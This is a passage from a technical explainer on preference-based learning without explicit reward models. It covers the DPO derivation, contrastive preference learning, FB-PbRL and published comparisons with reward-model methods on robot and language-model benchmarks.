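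π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a policy π is optimal:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β × ln Z

Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which needs only the difference between two rewards. With y_A the preferred answer and y_B the rejected one, the loss is

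loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−(h_A − h_B))) ), where h = β × ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

The quantity h is the hidden reward. An answer has a high hidden reward if training has made it more likely than it was under the starting model. Minimising the loss fits this reward to the labels and trains the policy at the same time, without generating any new answers.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The hidden rewards are 0.07 and −0.07, and the predicted probability of the teacher's choice is only 53 per cent. To reach 73 per cent, the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one must grow to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times their value before training. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens, making each one only 5 per cent more likely is roughly enough.

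Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this hidden form can represent any set of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can. DPO therefore removes the separate reward network but still assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, so it has the same mismatch when they do not. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard DPO also assumes that all annotators want the same thing, which favours the majority.

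Rafailov's first experiment trained models to write positive film reviews, with a classifier supplying the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the starting model, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Training on the true reward rules out reward-model errors, so part of DPO's advantage must have come from easier optimisation.

An AI judge compared each method's summaries of forum posts with human-written ones. It preferred DPO's summaries 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the rates fell to 36 per cent for DPO and 26 per cent for PPO. The models had at most six billion parameters, and the researchers did not settle how well DPO generalises compared with an explicit reward model.

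### Contrastive preference learning

DPO treats a whole answer as one action, which does not suit a robot that acts hundreds of times. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extends DPO to sequences of actions by assuming that people judge by regret.

The regret of a step is minus its action's advantage under the best policy. If the policy also earns a bonus of size α for unpredictability, as in soft actor-critic, the best policy satisfies

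advantage = α × ln π(a|s)

An action's advantage can therefore be read off its probability. Leaving out the discount factor, the predicted preference becomes

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (L_A − L_B)))

where L is the sum of ln π(a|s) over the steps of a segment. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in segment A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in segment B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The products are 0.20 and 0.02, so with α = 1 the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is 0.20 / 0.22, or 91 per cent. Training adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the labels. DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both start from the same state.

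This approach also determines the missing zero point, because adding a constant to every log-probability would stop the probabilities from summing to 1. Hejna and colleagues proved that the method finds the best policy if it has unlimited labels from a teacher who follows the regret rule.

With few labels, many policies fit them equally well, and some of those policies favour actions that don't appear in the recordings. To prevent this, the method gives rejected segments less weight, using the λ parameter from DPPO.

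Hejna's team tested contrastive preference learning on six robot-arm tasks, against a two-step method that learned a reward and then used IQL. When the policy received exact positions and each segment appeared in only one comparison, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images and the same sparse comparisons, the two methods were about equal on most tasks. Contrastive preference learning took 10.2 hours to train from images, compared with 16.5 for the two-step method, and used less than a quarter of the parameters. However, a program generated the labels from regret, as contrastive preference learning assumes. Hejna's team argue that such labels should help the two-step method too, because it can learn a more informative reward from them.

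The results with real labels were less clear. The team used the same human comparisons for Hopper and Walker as An's team and, like them, first trained a preference predictor to label more pairs. The table combines the two papers' results. The two-step method is Preference Transformer with IQL in both papers, but its scores differ widely between them.

| Dataset | Two-step, in An's paper | Two-step, in Hejna's paper | DPPO | Contrastive preference learning |
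|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, with expert recordings | 68 | 87 | 107 | 109 |
| Hopper, recordings from training | 60 | 79 | 73 | 72 |
| Walker, with expert recordings | 110 | 110 | 109 | 109 |
| Walker, recordings from training | 43 | 77 | 51 | 48 |
| Average | 70 | 88 | 85 | 85 |

DPPO scores 15 points higher than the two-step method's weaker figures, but both direct methods score three points lower than its stronger ones. An's team used only 100 of the 500 labels for the last Walker dataset, which may explain part of the gap in that row. Without that dataset, the direct methods average 96 and 97, while the two-step method averages 79 on the weaker figures and 92 on the stronger ones. The direct methods' remaining lead over the stronger figures comes entirely from one Hopper dataset. Hopper and Walker are also the robots on which agents trained on deliberately wrong rewards can score well.

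Hejna and colleagues suspect that their method did badly on the last dataset because one person had labelled it by a fixed set of rules and may not have judged by regret. Learning without a reward model therefore still requires an assumption about how people choose. Later papers, including *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), still use the method.

### FB-PbRL and its controlled comparison

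*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* proposes FB-PbRL, a method that addresses the shortage of preference labels by learning as much as possible before using any.

1. It trains on recordings without rewards or labels. A *backward* network gives each state a list of 50 or 100 features, and a *forward* network predicts which features the robot will encounter later if it takes a given action.
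2. A policy learns to pursue any task expressed as a list of weights z on those features.
3. For each labelled segment, the method averages the features over the steps. It then searches for weights that give preferred segments higher scores than rejected ones.
4. It fine-tunes the networks and the policy for the task while it continues to adjust z.

If z · f is the weighted sum of a segment's average features f, the search in the third step uses

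P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z · f_A − z · f_B)))

Suppose the features of A average (0.6, 0.2), those of B average (0.1, 0.5), and z is (1, −1). A scores 0.4 and B scores −0.4, so the predicted probability that A is preferred is 69 per cent.

The researchers derive this formula from the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. FB-PbRL has no separate reward network, but z serves as a very small reward model. As long as the features are fixed, the search can't get stuck at a poor local optimum, and it fits at most 100 numbers, whereas a network would have thousands.

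To test whether this helps, the team built a version of the same system that trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and uses its rewards to choose z and guide further training. The table shows average returns (out of 1,000) over four tasks per robot, with 2,000 labels from a scripted teacher. It also includes DPPO and two methods with reward models: OPRL, which chooses which pairs to ask about, and LiRE, which learns from ranked lists of segments.

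| Robot | DPPO | LiRE | OPRL | FB system with a reward model | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 313 | 276 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 232 | 254 | 601 | 795 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 379 | 631 | 714 | 847 |

FB-PbRL outperforms its counterpart with a reward model on all three robots. The paper's main results list its Walker score as 763 instead of 795, which is still well ahead. The scripted teacher compared pairs by summed reward and called close ones equal, so the gain cannot come from a better account of how people choose. It probably comes from learning fewer numbers from the same labels.

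The two versions were also trained differently. The one with a reward model had one million steps of ordinary pre-training and two million steps guided by the learned reward, while FB-PbRL had three million steps of pre-training and one million of fine-tuning. The reward model also changed how the critic learned. The comparison is better controlled than most, but these differences mean it does not isolate the effect of the reward model.

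On Cheetah and Walker, most of the improvement over OPRL comes from what the FB system's two versions, with and without a reward model, have in common. The version with a reward model still scored more than twice as much as OPRL on Walker. On these robots, good features learned without labels seem to matter more than whether the method has a reward model.

### Where direct methods fail

The same table is evidence against the idea that reward models are the main problem. OPRL beat DPPO on all three robots, by 631 to 309 on Quadruped. OPRL had the advantage of choosing its own questions, but LiRE also beat DPPO on Cheetah and Quadruped without that advantage.

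A likely reason is that the recordings came from robots exploring without a task, so they contain little skilled behaviour to copy. The FB-PbRL team chose them partly to avoid datasets on which agents score well whatever the reward. They ran DPPO with λ = 0.1, which gives rejected segments little influence and makes the method close to imitation. DPPO also lacks a critic, which could work out that a mediocre recorded action leads to a good state. It may also have performed worse because a team other than its developers configured it.

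The order reversed on the robot hand task, which used human labels and demonstrations, with DPPO averaging 76 and LiRE 9. FB-PbRL averaged 80, but it needed an added imitation term for this task.

FB-PbRL also depends on the recordings. In a four-room maze, it scored 927 when the goal was in the room where every recording began, and 6 when the goal was in a room that few recordings reached.

Direct methods are also vulnerable to wrong labels. An and colleagues acknowledge that DPPO does not model label noise. DPPO also discards the predictor's confidence, so a preference predicted with 51 per cent confidence affects training as strongly as one predicted with 99 per cent. When the FB-PbRL team added errors to the Quadruped labels, both methods they plotted, FB-PbRL and DPPO, performed worse as the error rate approached 50 per cent. FB-PbRL still performed well with 20 per cent errors, but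 its lead over DPPO shrank near 50 per cent.

DPO has the same weakness. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) analyses a family of losses that includes DPO's, for training runs of limited length. Its guarantees weaken as the error rate in the labels rises, at a rate that depends on the number of labels and how the preference data are distributed.

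### Comparisons on language models

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo et al., 2026) compared DPO on language models with GRPO guided by a learned reward model, using the same human preference dataset, HH-RLHF, for both. As DPO moved further from the starting model, it predicted unseen labels more accurately, but its win rate, the share of prompts on which its answers beat the starting model's, rose and then fell. With GRPO, predicted reward and win rate rose together throughout the experiment. Before DPO's win rate began to fall, however, it was higher than GRPO's at a similar KL divergence.

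The researchers attribute both results to the data each method learns from. DPO learns from real human labels, but only on a fixed set of answers, which become less and less like the policy's own. GRPO learns from the policy's current answers, but a reward model scores them and may be wrong. DPO's decline is further evidence that direct methods can over-optimise, as the 2024 study of scaling laws mentioned earlier found.

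Comparisons between DPO and methods with a reward model are easy to get wrong because, as *DDO-RM* (2026) points out, the two do not use the same information. A fair comparison of two ways of using a reward model should keep the reward model, the prompts and the number of generated answers the same.

In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent following a language model's plans succeeded 21 per cent of the time when the model was trained with DPO and 18 per cent when it was trained with GRPO. The researchers attribute DPO's lead to the task, which only required ranking plans for the same instruction. GRPO trained on scores from carrying out the plans, so the comparison is not evidence about learned reward models.

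Theoretical work also hasn't shown that one approach is better in general. The title of *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) indicates that the two match only under certain conditions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) describes an earlier hypothesis that reward models help when the reward is simpler than the policy that maximises it. In Hopper, for example, the reward is a one-line formula, while a policy that hops must coordinate three joints in every posture the robot can reach. If the reward model can exploit that simplicity, it needs fewer labels, and reinforcement learning can then find the policy without further labels from the teacher.

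### The case for keeping a reward model

The main practical argument for a reward model is that it can score new behaviour that nobody has labelled, as it did for nearly all of Hopper's backflip training. Basic DPO learns only from labelled answers.

DPO's hidden reward can partly fill this gap. Ultra-DPO adds a second term to DPO's loss that scores the policy's new answers with the hidden reward, and He et al. report that it outperformed both DPO and methods with a reward model. But the added term contains no new human judgement. Apart from its KL penalty, it favours answers that training has already made more likely, so it can also reinforce mistakes.

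Wording also seems to cause more errors in a hidden reward model than in an explicit one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same six language models, on the same data and with the same loss. The explicit ones were usually more accurate on ordinary test answers and on paraphrased or translated answers. The hidden ones did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were not in the training data.

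The difference comes from how each computes its score. An explicit reward model applies a small set of weights to the network's internal summary of the answer, which tends to be similar for two answers with the same meaning. A hidden reward depends on the probabilities of the answer's exact words. Training that raises the hidden reward of "the bridge is safe" may therefore leave the reward of "you can cross without danger" unchanged, or lower it.

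The team tested another explanation, that a hidden reward model does worse because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of reward model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. On new networks, the hidden reward model was right 99.3 per cent of the time and the explicit one 98.0 per cent, even though the language model behind the hidden one could not produce a single correct route.

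A separate reward model is also easier to reuse if it has learned the real reward. If someone moves the exit of a maze, such a model can be used to train a new policy without new labels. A policy learned directly from preferences would keep heading for the old exit until people had compared new clips.
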